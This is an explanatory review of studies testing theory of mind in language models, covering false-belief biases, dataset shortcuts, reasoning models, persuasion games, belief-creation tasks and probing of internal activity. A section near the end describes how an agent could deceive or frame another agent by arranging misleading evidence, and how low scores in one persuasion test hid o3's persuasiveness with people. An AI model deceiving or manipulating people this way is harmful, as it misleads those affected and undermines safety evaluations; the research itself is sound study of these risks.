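The items come from a 2023 experiment by Sean Trott and colleagues. In one story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and his bag in the study, and Seana moves the keys to the study. Ed either sees the move or doesn't. The final sentence is either "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the". The order in which the story mentions the two rooms also varies, in two places. Twelve stories with 16 versions each make 192 items. The items are balanced, so a model that always names the original room, or always names the last room mentioned, gets exactly half right.

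Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the items to 17 open-weight models, whose parameters are public. They counted the room with the higher probability as the model's answer. The table shows the accuracy of four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of the main stage of training, with parameter counts in billions (B).

| Ending and story | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thinks", false belief | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
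| "Thinks", true belief | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| "Goes to get", false belief | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| "Goes to get", true belief | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |

The 13B model scored 94% on false-belief stories with "thinks", but the true-belief controls show that it mostly named the original room whether or not Ed had seen the keys move.

Across the 17 models, the ending "goes to get" also made false-belief stories harder and true-belief stories easier than "thinks" did. Kouwenhoven and colleagues estimate this interaction at 2.07 on the log-odds scale (95% credible interval 1.70 to 2.46). Since e^2.07 is about 7.9, the odds ratio for a correct answer with "goes to get" versus "thinks" was nearly eight times as large in true-belief stories as in false-belief ones.

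The reason is probably how people use the verb "thinks". Someone who knows the keys are in the study would normally say "Ed knows they are in the study". Saying "Ed thinks they are in the study" suggests the speaker is unsure or believes Ed is wrong. Linguists call this hint an anti-presupposition. A model trained on text could learn that what follows "thinks" is often false, and so be biased towards the room where the keys are not.

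Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this by changing activity inside OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They calculated the average difference in activity between matched items with the two endings, then added that difference while the model processed other stories ending in "goes to get". Accuracy rose on false-belief stories and fell on true-belief ones, much as if the sentence had contained "thinks".

A bias of this kind can hide an ability or make a model appear to have one it lacks. One way to separate bias from ability is to calculate how much more often the model names the original room when Ed missed the move than when he saw it. For the 13B model with "thinks", the rates were 94% and 81%, a difference of about 13 points. With "goes to get", they were 54% and 10%, a difference of 44 points. The model's answers therefore did depend on what Ed had seen, and this was easier to detect without the misleading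 verb "thinks".

Averaged over the two endings, the difference is 3 points for the 1B model, 15 for the 7B, 28 for the 13B and 46 for the 32B. Kouwenhoven and colleagues correctly report that larger models do better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones, but these four models also got steadily better at telling the two kinds of story apart as size increased.

### Forty-one models and 613 people

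In a larger comparison, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on the same 192 items. The human results came from existing data on 613 people, who had each completed one story. Fourteen of the models (34%) were reliably sensitive to whether the character had seen the move. The best models got 74.5% of the items right, the average model 56.4%, and people 82.7%.

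The 34% is partly due to the choice of models, many of which were small. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, and all seven of the larger models in a supplementary test were sensitive to what the character had seen. With only 12 basic stories, the test could also have missed weak effects.

People showed the "thinks" bias too. Their odds of naming the original location were about 2.8 times as high with "thinks" as with the other ending (coefficient 1.02, standard error 0.27), which put them almost exactly in the middle of the models. But people's answers depended much more on what the character had seen than any model's did. Trott and colleagues conclude that a learner could pick up the bias from patterns in text alone, while human sensitivity to what others know may require more than those patterns.

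The first conclusion is well supported. The second is less secure, because the sample left out the strongest commercial models and sensitivity was still increasing with model size. In the human data, people who understand belief also make mistakes on true-belief stories with "thinks", so such a mistake is not a sign of a missing ability. Some models differ from people in the size of the error. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that adults also find the true-belief versions somewhat harder, but that the gap is far larger in models.

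### Training models for the tests

One way to try to improve models that do badly on theory-of-mind tests is to train them on such tests. Sarangi and Salam (2025) tried this in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it wrote out its reasoning in the right format and answered correctly. The training items came from seven combinations of three public datasets.

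Scores on the training datasets rose sharply. On FANToM, which consists of conversations that characters join and leave, accuracy went from 27% to 91.5%. But on OpenToM, a dataset left out of training, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. When a new question format required the model trained on FANToM to list which characters knew something, it did no better than before training, even though the conversations were of the same kind.

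The results on Hi-ToM, a dataset of questions about nested beliefs, were stranger. Hi-ToM numbers its orders one lower than Street and colleagues do, so a first-order question is only about what one character thinks. One model was trained on questions of the first three orders but none of the fourth.

| Order of question | Before training | After training on orders 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8% | 73.3% |
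| Second | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| Third | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| Fourth | 34.2% | 94.2% |

Questions should get harder as they involve more minds, and they mostly did for the untrained model. After training, the model did best on the most complicated questions, which suggested to Sarangi and Salam that it had learned a pattern in how the stories were built.

A year later, *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, ICML 2026) identified a likely pattern. Suppose the question is where Ann thinks Ben thinks Carl thinks the beans are. Answering it properly means working out what all three characters saw, but in Hi-ToM one can usually ignore Ben and Carl and name the place where the beans were when Ann left. This rule gives the right answer to 95% of all the questions and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones.

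The researchers found such rules by asking a language model to suggest them. They turned each suggestion into a simple program h and tested it on items it had not been based on. They counted a rule as a shortcut if

accuracy of h − baseline accuracy ≥ 0.2,

where the baseline is guessing or always giving the commonest answer, whichever does better. They also checked whether superficial features, such as the length of an answer, gave it away. Four of the eight datasets they examined were prone to shortcuts, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training. Questions about where a character believes something is were more vulnerable than questions about intentions.

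Sarangi and Salam's result may therefore have more to do with the datasets than with small models. Zhong and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on one of the flawed datasets, ExploreToM, and its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to 35.3%. When they instead trained it on OpenToM, where they had found no shortcuts, it improved on two datasets it had not been trained on.

| Training on OpenToM | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
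|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Learning to copy correct answers | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 70.4% | 71.0% |

The evidence for a general improvement is still weak. The gain was only three points on ToMATO, a dataset of conversations that provides the cleaner test. The gain on ExploreToM was larger, but it is harder to interpret because the researchers had found shortcuts in that dataset. OpenToM may also contain undiscovered shortcuts, since the researchers estimate that language models find about 80% of simple ones.

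Altered stories provide better evidence. Zhong and colleagues changed single details, such as "like" to "dislike", to reverse the correct answer. On rewritten OpenToM stories, the model that had learned to copy answers fell from 83% to 66%, while the one trained to reason fell from 89% to 81%. Whatever the second model had learned, it depended less on details irrelevant to the answer.

### Reasoning models on new alterations

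Large reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, have had much more training of this kind, mostly on mathematics and programming. In *Traces of Social Competence*, reasoning versions of open-weight models showed an even stronger "thinks" effect than other versions. But Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared the probabilities of two words directly, so these models could not write out any reasoning first.

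De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) ran a fairer test in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They wrote new stories using the principles behind Ullman's alterations, in case his originals were in the training data. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude both with and without reasoning. Each answer earned full marks only if the explanation was also right, and half marks if it came close or if the model corrected itself. The table gives the average over two questions for each alteration.

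| Change to the story | Claude, no reasoning | Claude, reasoning | GPT-5 | R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, see-through container | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Wrong label, character can't read | 75% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Wrong label, friend tells the truth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Wrong label, character wrote it | 50% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
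| Moved object, see-through containers | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Moved object, on instead of in | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Moved object, character is told | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reasoning models clearly handle most of the alterations that GPT-3.5 failed. The comparison between the two versions of Claude is the most useful because it suggests that the written reasoning itself helped. However, there are only two questions per change, so the individual percentages mean little. Neither the paper nor the two studies of open-weight models tested models from the second half of 2026.

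All five models failed when the object sat on the containers, and only GPT-5 scored any points when the containers were transparent. De Haan and colleagues argue that these changes aren't trivial. People picture the room and notice at once that the returning character would see the object, but a model that works only from text has to infer this in several steps. If so, the models fail at reasoning about the scene rather than about beliefs.

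This can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning models did well on the see-through container with the wrong label, which also requires realising that people can see through things. The failed stories have a different plot. In its reasoning summary for one of them, Claude described the problem as a classic false belief task and then gave the classic answer. It seems to have followed the old pattern, even though it had reasoned through the other stories correctly.

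*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) offers a way to tell the two explanations apart. It alters the transparent-container story in small steps, for example by stating that the character can see what is inside. If a model answers correctly once the story states that fact, it could work out the character's belief from the fact but had not inferred the fact itself. If the model still repeats the label, the better explanation is that it is following the familiar plot. The same method could be used on the moved-object stories that the reasoning models got wrong.

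Ullman did not test people on his altered stories. Doing so would also help, because people failed half of the altered stories in Strachan and colleagues' study. Some of Ullman's wording is confusing even to someone who pictures the scene. When asked where John "will look for" a cat in a glass box, a reader may reasonably think that John doesn't need to look for a cat he can see, and so take the question to be about where he would go first. Ullman's question about what John thinks avoids this problem, but GPT-3.5 failed that too.

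### More robust, or differently biased

De Haan and colleagues conclude that training in reasoning has made models more robust without giving them a new kind of theory of mind. They argue that earlier models could already solve these problems, but odd wording easily led them to wrong answers. In one example, Claude without reasoning answered that Jake, who had put toys in a shoe box and labelled it himself, would believe the label. When asked why, it gave the right answer with a good explanation. The model seems to have had the ability already, but "Why?" can also hint that an answer is wrong, so it matters whether the model sticks to its correct answers when asked "Why?" about those too.

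Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues tested OpenAI's models on reworded moved-object stories, running the reasoning models at different levels of effort. Their results, published in 2025 and reproduced by de Haan and colleagues, are a reason not to rely on false-belief scores alone.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
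| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini went from mediocre to nearly perfect on false-belief stories, but its true-belief score fell by the same amount. The extra reasoning changed which stories it got wrong but not how many. For o1, more effort raised the true-belief score and barely lowered the false-belief score, so it improved overall. It still got half of the true-belief stories wrong.

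Greater robustness is evidence that a model isn't using the simplest shortcuts. A model that answers from a friend's report rather than a printed label, or predicts that a character who wrote the label won't be fooled by it, is not just repeating labels. But it may have learned a longer list of exceptions. Something like a list would help explain the models' failures with see-through containers and with objects placed on top of containers.

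To test whether reasoning training adds an ability or only makes an existing one more reliable, De Haan and colleagues suggest comparing a reasoning model with its base model, giving the base model many attempts at each problem. If the base model is right at least once, it could already reach the solution. This would not work well for most of the stories in this section, because they have only two possible answers. A model guessing between two containers has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. The comparison would need stories with many possible answers, or a way of marking the reasoning as well as the answer.

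## Whether models use beliefs consistently and act on them

A model can answer a false-belief question correctly but be unable to use the answer for anything else. If it attributes a belief to Sally, it should also be able to use that belief to explain why she went to the basket and to decide what to do when it has to work with her. Researchers have tested both abilities, by checking whether a model's answers to different questions are consistent and by putting models in situations where they have to act.

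### Predictions and explanations

A theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions should make it possible both to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o has such a theory, even an unusual one.

In the ContainerWorld task, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt describes what Jason believes is in each container and which fruit he likes, and GPT-4o predicts which container he will open. The researchers tested GPT-4o on all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and compared its answers with those of several simple programs. One program took account of beliefs, desires and effort, and the others ignored at least one of these.

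A rational Jason walks to the basket only if he thinks it holds something he likes and the box doesn't. That happens in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so always answering "box" would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o's answers agreed best with the full program, which suggests it took some account of Jason's beliefs.

The researchers then set the same problem at a film festival. The character can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and each film may be action, romance or both. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48. Its inferences about beliefs carried over fairly well (0.78), but its inferences about desires hardly did (0.18).

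However, the two worlds aren't quite equivalent. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of a film and might wait for a pure action film. An observer who reasoned this way would change 2 of the 27 predictions. This would lower a perfect correlation to about 0.8, which explains some of the shortfall but not most of it.

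The most interesting test compares GPT-4o only with itself. Its predictions of actions imply what it should infer when it sees an action:

P(desire | action, belief) ∝ P(action | desire, belief) × P(desire).

GPT-4o's direct answers about what a person likes did not match the answers implied by its own predictions of what the person would do. Suppose Jason believes that the box holds only oranges and the basket only apples. GPT-4o might predict that he walks to the basket with probability 0.9 if he likes only apples, 0.1 if he likes only oranges, and 0.1 if he likes both. If the three preferences are equally likely beforehand and Jason walks to the basket, GPT-4o should assign a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 82%, to his liking only apples.

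Muchovej and colleagues also tried a more lenient check, which requires only that the model's explanation of an action lead it to predict that same action. If GPT-4o explains the walk by saying that Jason likes oranges, but predicts that a Jason who likes oranges would open the box, its answers don't fit any single theory. GPT-4o fell short on this check too, in both worlds.

This kind of test is fairer than most, because a model with a strange but consistent theory would pass. The result is limited, though, because the researchers tested only one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. They also read its predictions from next-word probabilities, so it had no chance to reason in writing. They expect other models to do similarly but did not test any. A reasoning model could check an explanation by working forward from it before answering.

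### Three questions about one story

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, had language models write two-sentence stories in which someone is unaware of an important fact, and kept the 1,147 that human annotators approved. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
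- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

Mary can't see into the can, so she doesn't know about the mould. She will therefore pay, and it is reasonable for her to do so. The researchers have tested 21 models, including some released after the paper first appeared. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
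|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" to the awareness questions would score 100%. The awareness scores are therefore weaker evidence than they appear for the usual interpretation, that models know what Mary knows but don't apply it. The test should also include matched stories in which the character is aware, for example because Mary opens the can first.

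There is better evidence that the models can use the information when it is in the prompt. When Gu and colleagues included the model's own answer to the awareness question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. GPT-4o's score rose to 83% on behaviour and 42% on judgement. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that the models do not take the character's ignorance into account unless the prompt mentions it.

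Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped less, and one of GPT-4o's answers shows why. In the story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned carefully about the danger of snake bites and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, but its reasoning left out how the neighbour would know about the snake.

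The results on the judgement question are harder to interpret. A score of 15% can't come from guessing, so GPT-4o must have systematically called the actions unreasonable. It may have ignored what Mary knew, or it may have taken the question to be whether buying mouldy chips is a good idea. The behaviour questions are harder to misread in this way, and GPT-5 still got more than a third of them wrong.

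### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the difference between them a "knowing-doing gap". Researchers often assume that a person who can predict a partner will use the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers should not assume the same of a language model.

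Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measure play by its regret:

regret per round = reward for the best reply − reward received.

A player that chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability scores 0 on average. If it could have scored 1 by winning every round, its regret is 1. The researchers separately asked each model to predict the opponent's moves, then calculated what the model's regret would have been if it had played the best reply to each prediction.

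| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama-2 predicted the opponent's moves almost perfectly, but its own play did not reflect those predictions. The researchers then gave a newer model, Llama-3 70B, the opponent's actual next move. Its regret was still 0.24, and fell to 0.15 when the prompt placed more emphasis on maximising reward. Unclear instructions may therefore explain part of the problem, but the model also had trouble working out the best reply from a long prompt.

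By contrast, the distilled DeepSeek model, a small reasoning model, played very well but predicted badly. One explanation is that it repeated whatever move had just won, which requires no prediction and works perfectly against an opponent that never changes. Against an opponent that responded to its moves, the model's regret rose to 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the simple program.

That program only keeps a table of which moves worked, yet it has good functional theory of mind by the researchers' definition. They accept this because they care whether an agent adapts, not how. So winning a game like this is weak evidence that the player attributes beliefs to anyone.

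### Persuading a target that has to be asked

In a harder game, the player must find out what its partner believes and then change those beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a game, called MindGames. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things the target may care about, such as the safety of language models or the speed of their development, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and cannot lie. The target does not know four of them.

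The target is a program that answers questions truthfully, volunteers nothing and always picks the best proposal given what it knows. It initially prefers a different proposal from the persuader's. If it learns two particular facts, it switches to the persuader's proposal, but if it learns everything, it prefers the third one, so the persuader has to choose which facts to share. The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the Revealed condition but has to ask in the Hidden condition.

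The chance of succeeding by luck is low. Suppose a persuader states six facts picked at random, possibly with repeats, and that either of the other two missing facts would spoil the plan. It succeeds if it avoids both of those and mentions both helpful ones:

(7/9)^6 × [1 − 2 × (6/7)^6 + (5/7)^6] ≈ 0.22 × 0.34 ≈ 0.075.

This matches the 7.5% that the researchers give for random disclosure. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, persuaded the target in 78% of Revealed games, but its success rate in Hidden games was not significantly above 10%, the researchers' generous estimate of chance. The 124 human participants succeeded in 29% of Hidden games and 22% of Revealed ones.

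o1-preview did very badly when it had to ask questions. It disclosed about 2.3 facts in its opening message, compared with 0.5 for people, and seldom asked about everything it needed. Its success rate rose to 60% when the prompt included an example of a successful game, and to 80% when the prompt offered an explicit choice between asking and disclosing on each turn. Although these figures come from only 20 games each, they suggest that o1-preview could plan with the answers but did not realise that it should ask for them. Models without reasoning training asked more questions in these variants but did no better, so they seem to have lacked the ability to plan as well.

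Moore and colleagues consider knowing to ask essential to theory of mind because it requires recognising that the other person may know and want different things. That seems right, although a model might also fail to ask because it doesn't expect the target to answer. Human participants did no better when the game showed them what the target knew and wanted, and some never succeeded while others nearly always did. The researchers suspect that many participants didn't fully understand the instructions.

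In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. They then replaced the program with people, who either played a role with assigned values or made up their own minds.

| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
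| Person with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| Person with own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

In Hidden games against the program, o3 asked nearly five questions per game, so failing to ask can't be the whole problem. It also disclosed 5.3 facts per game, about twice as many as people did. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 has learned associations between mental states and behaviour but has no causal understanding of them. They acknowledge that limits in planning or memory, or difficulty with such an unhelpful partner, could produce the same scores. o3's 65% score in the Revealed condition shows that it can often work out which facts will persuade a target whose beliefs and values it knows.

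Against human targets, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, though its lead was significant only in the Revealed condition. It asked about 0.4 questions per Hidden game when targets had assigned values, and the researchers calculated that only 2% of those conversations would have persuaded the program. People often volunteered what they wanted to know, and a person with nothing to lose may go along with a partner's preference. Stating many facts in favour of one proposal is a fixed strategy that works on people but fails against the program. The samples are small (the 94% is 17 games out of 18), but they are enough to show that successful persuasion is poor evidence of reasoning about beliefs.

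### Creating a belief without talking

Conversation gives a persuader many ways to succeed, so Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, removed it by reversing the Sally-Anne task. The model must bring about a belief instead of predicting one. For example, its goal may be for Olivia to believe the clock is in the cupboard when it is somewhere else. The model can send characters in and out of rooms and move objects, and the characters always obey. Some goals involve beliefs about beliefs, and some combine up to three requirements.

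The researchers tested six models on 600 tasks and compared them with 40 people, who used a drag-and-drop version after passing two easy tasks. They also turned each goal into a story with questions, and a model passed a story only if it answered every question correctly. The table gives pass rates on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Acting | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
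| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |

People scored between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two larger Claude models, the gap between the columns suggests that planning was the main difficulty, since these models could usually follow who believed what in a finished story. GPT-5 had no such gap. It passed both versions of 276 tasks, close to the roughly 269 we would expect if success on the two versions were independent. We would expect more overlap if both versions depend on the same ability, unless most of GPT-5's errors were random slips.

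GPT-5 may have used a simple recipe for giving someone a false belief about an object: let them see it, send them out of the room and move it. A model trained on stories about Sally and Anne would have learned this sequence well. The recipe doesn't work for every task, because steps that mislead one character may inform another whose belief also matters. But Slater and colleagues say that they cannot rule out shortcuts. It would be useful to add characters who sometimes refuse to leave or who look back through the door, so that the model has to revise its plan.

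The researchers also report that GPT-5 was less robust than people because its score varied more between settings such as a hotel and a hospital. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Its variance across the five settings was 0.0022, and with 120 tasks in each, chance alone could produce up to

0.8 × 0.2 / 120 ≈ 0.0013.

### Sharing what one knows

In the tests described so far, only one player has to plan. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead places teams of agents, usually two or three, in a simulated 3D house. Each agent can enter only some rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach it. The team succeeds if everything is in the right state at the end. Each agent then answers questions about what its partners know.

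On the hard set of tasks, the seven models succeeded in about 5% of single attempts on average, but answered 45% of the questions correctly. None of them completed any task in all three attempts, but that is a stricter measure and isn't comparable with the 45%. Part of the large gap between 5% and 45% comes from how the researchers made the tasks. They generated the hard set mostly from examples that current models had failed to complete, which selects for tasks that models fail to complete, but not for questions they fail to answer.

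On the standard set, which relied somewhat less on such examples, the gap depends on the model.

| Model | Tasks completed | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% |

The two Gemini models did better at acting than at reporting beliefs. They may have used beliefs they couldn't state, or many of the tasks may not have required beliefs at all.

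Juneja and colleagues kept a task only if the agents could complete it when every agent had all the private information. This is a good control because it rules out failures to carry out basic actions, such as opening a fridge. But sharing all the information also removes the need to decide whom to tell and when, so the control doesn't separate a failure to work out what partners know from a failure to plan a few messages well.

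The researchers examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to poor coordination of knowledge. In one, the only agent that knew the right table began by messaging a partner it wasn't allowed to contact, then sent an irrelevant fact to the partner it could reach. That looks more like ignoring the rules of the task than misjudging what anyone believed. In other cases, an agent opened a fridge as planned but never told the teammates who needed to know, which looks much more like a failure to track others' knowledge. The study has no human comparison, so we don't know how often people limited to so few messages would make the same mistakes.

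### Choosing the same word

In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (July 2026), Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues removed nearly all the planning. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and win if they pick the same word without communicating. They need to find a Schelling point, a choice each player expects the other to find natural. For a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". Both players know how much each has been told.

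| Who knows the other's profession | Expected choice |
|---|---|
| Both players | Stitches, which suits both |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel, because the surgeon can't take the tailor into account |
| Neither player | Bicycle, which favours neither profession |

The words stay the same but the best choice changes with what the players know, so a model can't win in all three conditions by always preferring one kind of word. A true-belief control works on the same principle. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. Most of the other 13 models did so only about 20–30% of the time when one player was uninformed. The errors usually came from the player who knew more, which chose its own word or the shared one as though its partner had the same information.

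When neither player knew the other's profession, most models almost never chose "bicycle" unless the prompt told them to think about the other player's knowledge, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction. It may be unfair to count some of these choices as failures, because "stitches" goes with both "scalpel" and "fabric" and a player could reasonably pick it as the word that links the others. But in most failures at least one player chose the word for its own profession, which is hard to justify when the partner doesn't know what that profession is.

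Other errors had nothing to do with belief. Some models invented rules, such as a reward for originality, and some described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose badly. Rocca and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best-scoring model, to classify these errors and write the word lists, so it was playing a game built from its own associations. Agreement is also easier when a model plays against a copy of itself. There were only ten scenarios, so a score of 20–30% with a given prompt means two or three games. The researchers plan to test people, which would show whether people naturally make the expected choices.

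### Why this matters for manipulation and deception

To deceive someone, an agent has to work out what they believe, decide what evidence would mislead them, and arrange for them to see it. Predicting where Sally will look requires only the first step. Safety researchers are therefore more interested in tests where a model has to change someone else's beliefs than in its scores on stories. Slater and colleagues describe an agent that does something it shouldn't and then frames another agent by making misleading evidence easy to find and hiding the rest, which it could do without saying anything false.

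The models they tested, like people, were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. They consider this a good sign for safety, but the difference may not last. Creating a false belief takes extra steps, because the agent must also control what the character doesn't see, so the difference should shrink as models get better at planning. It was already much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other capable models. None of the interactive tests described here included a model released after July 2026.

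The tests measure what a model can do when assigned the goal, not whether it would choose to deceive. The characters also obey every instruction, which real people would not do. A low score is also weak evidence that a model is safe, at least for persuasion. o3 would have appeared harmless in a safety test based only on the Hidden games against the program, but it was at least as persuasive as people when the targets were human. Being persuaded did not usually leave those targets worse off. When they had assigned values, their choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been, and were better in 19% of games.

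Newer tests try to separate these possibilities. *Mind or Message?* (2026) combines negotiations with questions about the other side, so that researchers can trace a bad deal to a particular mistake about what the partner wants. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), one agent knows which of two boxes contains money and must either help or mislead its partner over ten rounds. The two conditions are useful to compare because they require much the same knowledge of the partner, but a model that helps well and misleads badly may be unwilling to deceive rather than unable. Varying what the partner has already seen would also help, because an agent that takes account of beliefs should change its approach when the partner has just looked inside, whereas one following a rule would still point to the empty box.

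## Evidence from inside the network

When a model's behaviour could come from either a shortcut or an ability, researchers can look for evidence inside the network if its weights are open. They can record the numbers the network computes while producing an answer, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes as a particular explanation predicts.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each token, and every layer of the network updates the list. These numbers make up the network's activity. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

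### Reading a belief with a probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. If x is the activity at some point in the network, the probe might estimate

P(statement is true) = σ(w · x + b),

where w is a list of weights, b is a single number, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers adjust w and b on examples with known answers, leave the network alone, and test the probe on new examples.

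In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did this with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2023. In one of their stories, Noor fills a jug with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. They followed each story with a statement about the milk. They trained one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true according to Noor, and another to predict whether it was true according to an all-seeing narrator.

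| Story | Statement | True for Noor | True for the narrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Noor sees the swap | Oat milk | No | No |
| Noor misses the swap | Almond milk | No | Yes |
| Noor misses the swap | Oat milk | Yes | No |

The probe could predict the narrator's answer from many attention heads. It could not predict Noor's answer from most heads, but its accuracy was above 80% for a group in the middle layers.

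The narrator's answer depends only on which milk the statement names, while Noor's depends on the combination of the milk and what she saw. A linear probe can only add up weighted evidence, so if the activity held those two facts separately, the probe could get at most three of the four rows right for Noor, or 75% if the rows are equally common. The best heads did better, which suggests that the network had combined the two facts before the probe read them.

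A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Large networks combine their inputs in many ways, and a probe can find a combination that no later part of the network uses. For example, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on texts stating that Anna believes a cup is blue and that in reality it is red. A probe of the model's activity at the colour word perfectly distinguished words that belonged to the belief from words that belonged to reality. But the part of that activity that controlled the model's answers about the colour didn't distinguish the two. The probe may have succeeded only because different words come before "blue" and "red".

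### Pushing the activity

To test whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the activity of the most informative heads while the model answered questions about the stories. The table shows the percentage of questions that Mistral and DeepSeek-7B-Chat, another small model from 2023, answered correctly. "Both" is the percentage of stories for which a model answered correctly both when the character saw the change and when the character did not.

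| Pattern added | Mistral: true belief | False belief | Both | DeepSeek: true belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| "The character believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| "The character believes this and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The third row illustrates the difference between decoding information from a model and showing that the model uses it. The probes could decode the character's belief along that direction, but pushing the activity along it hardly changed Mistral's answers. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a stronger signal about reality outweighed the belief signal.

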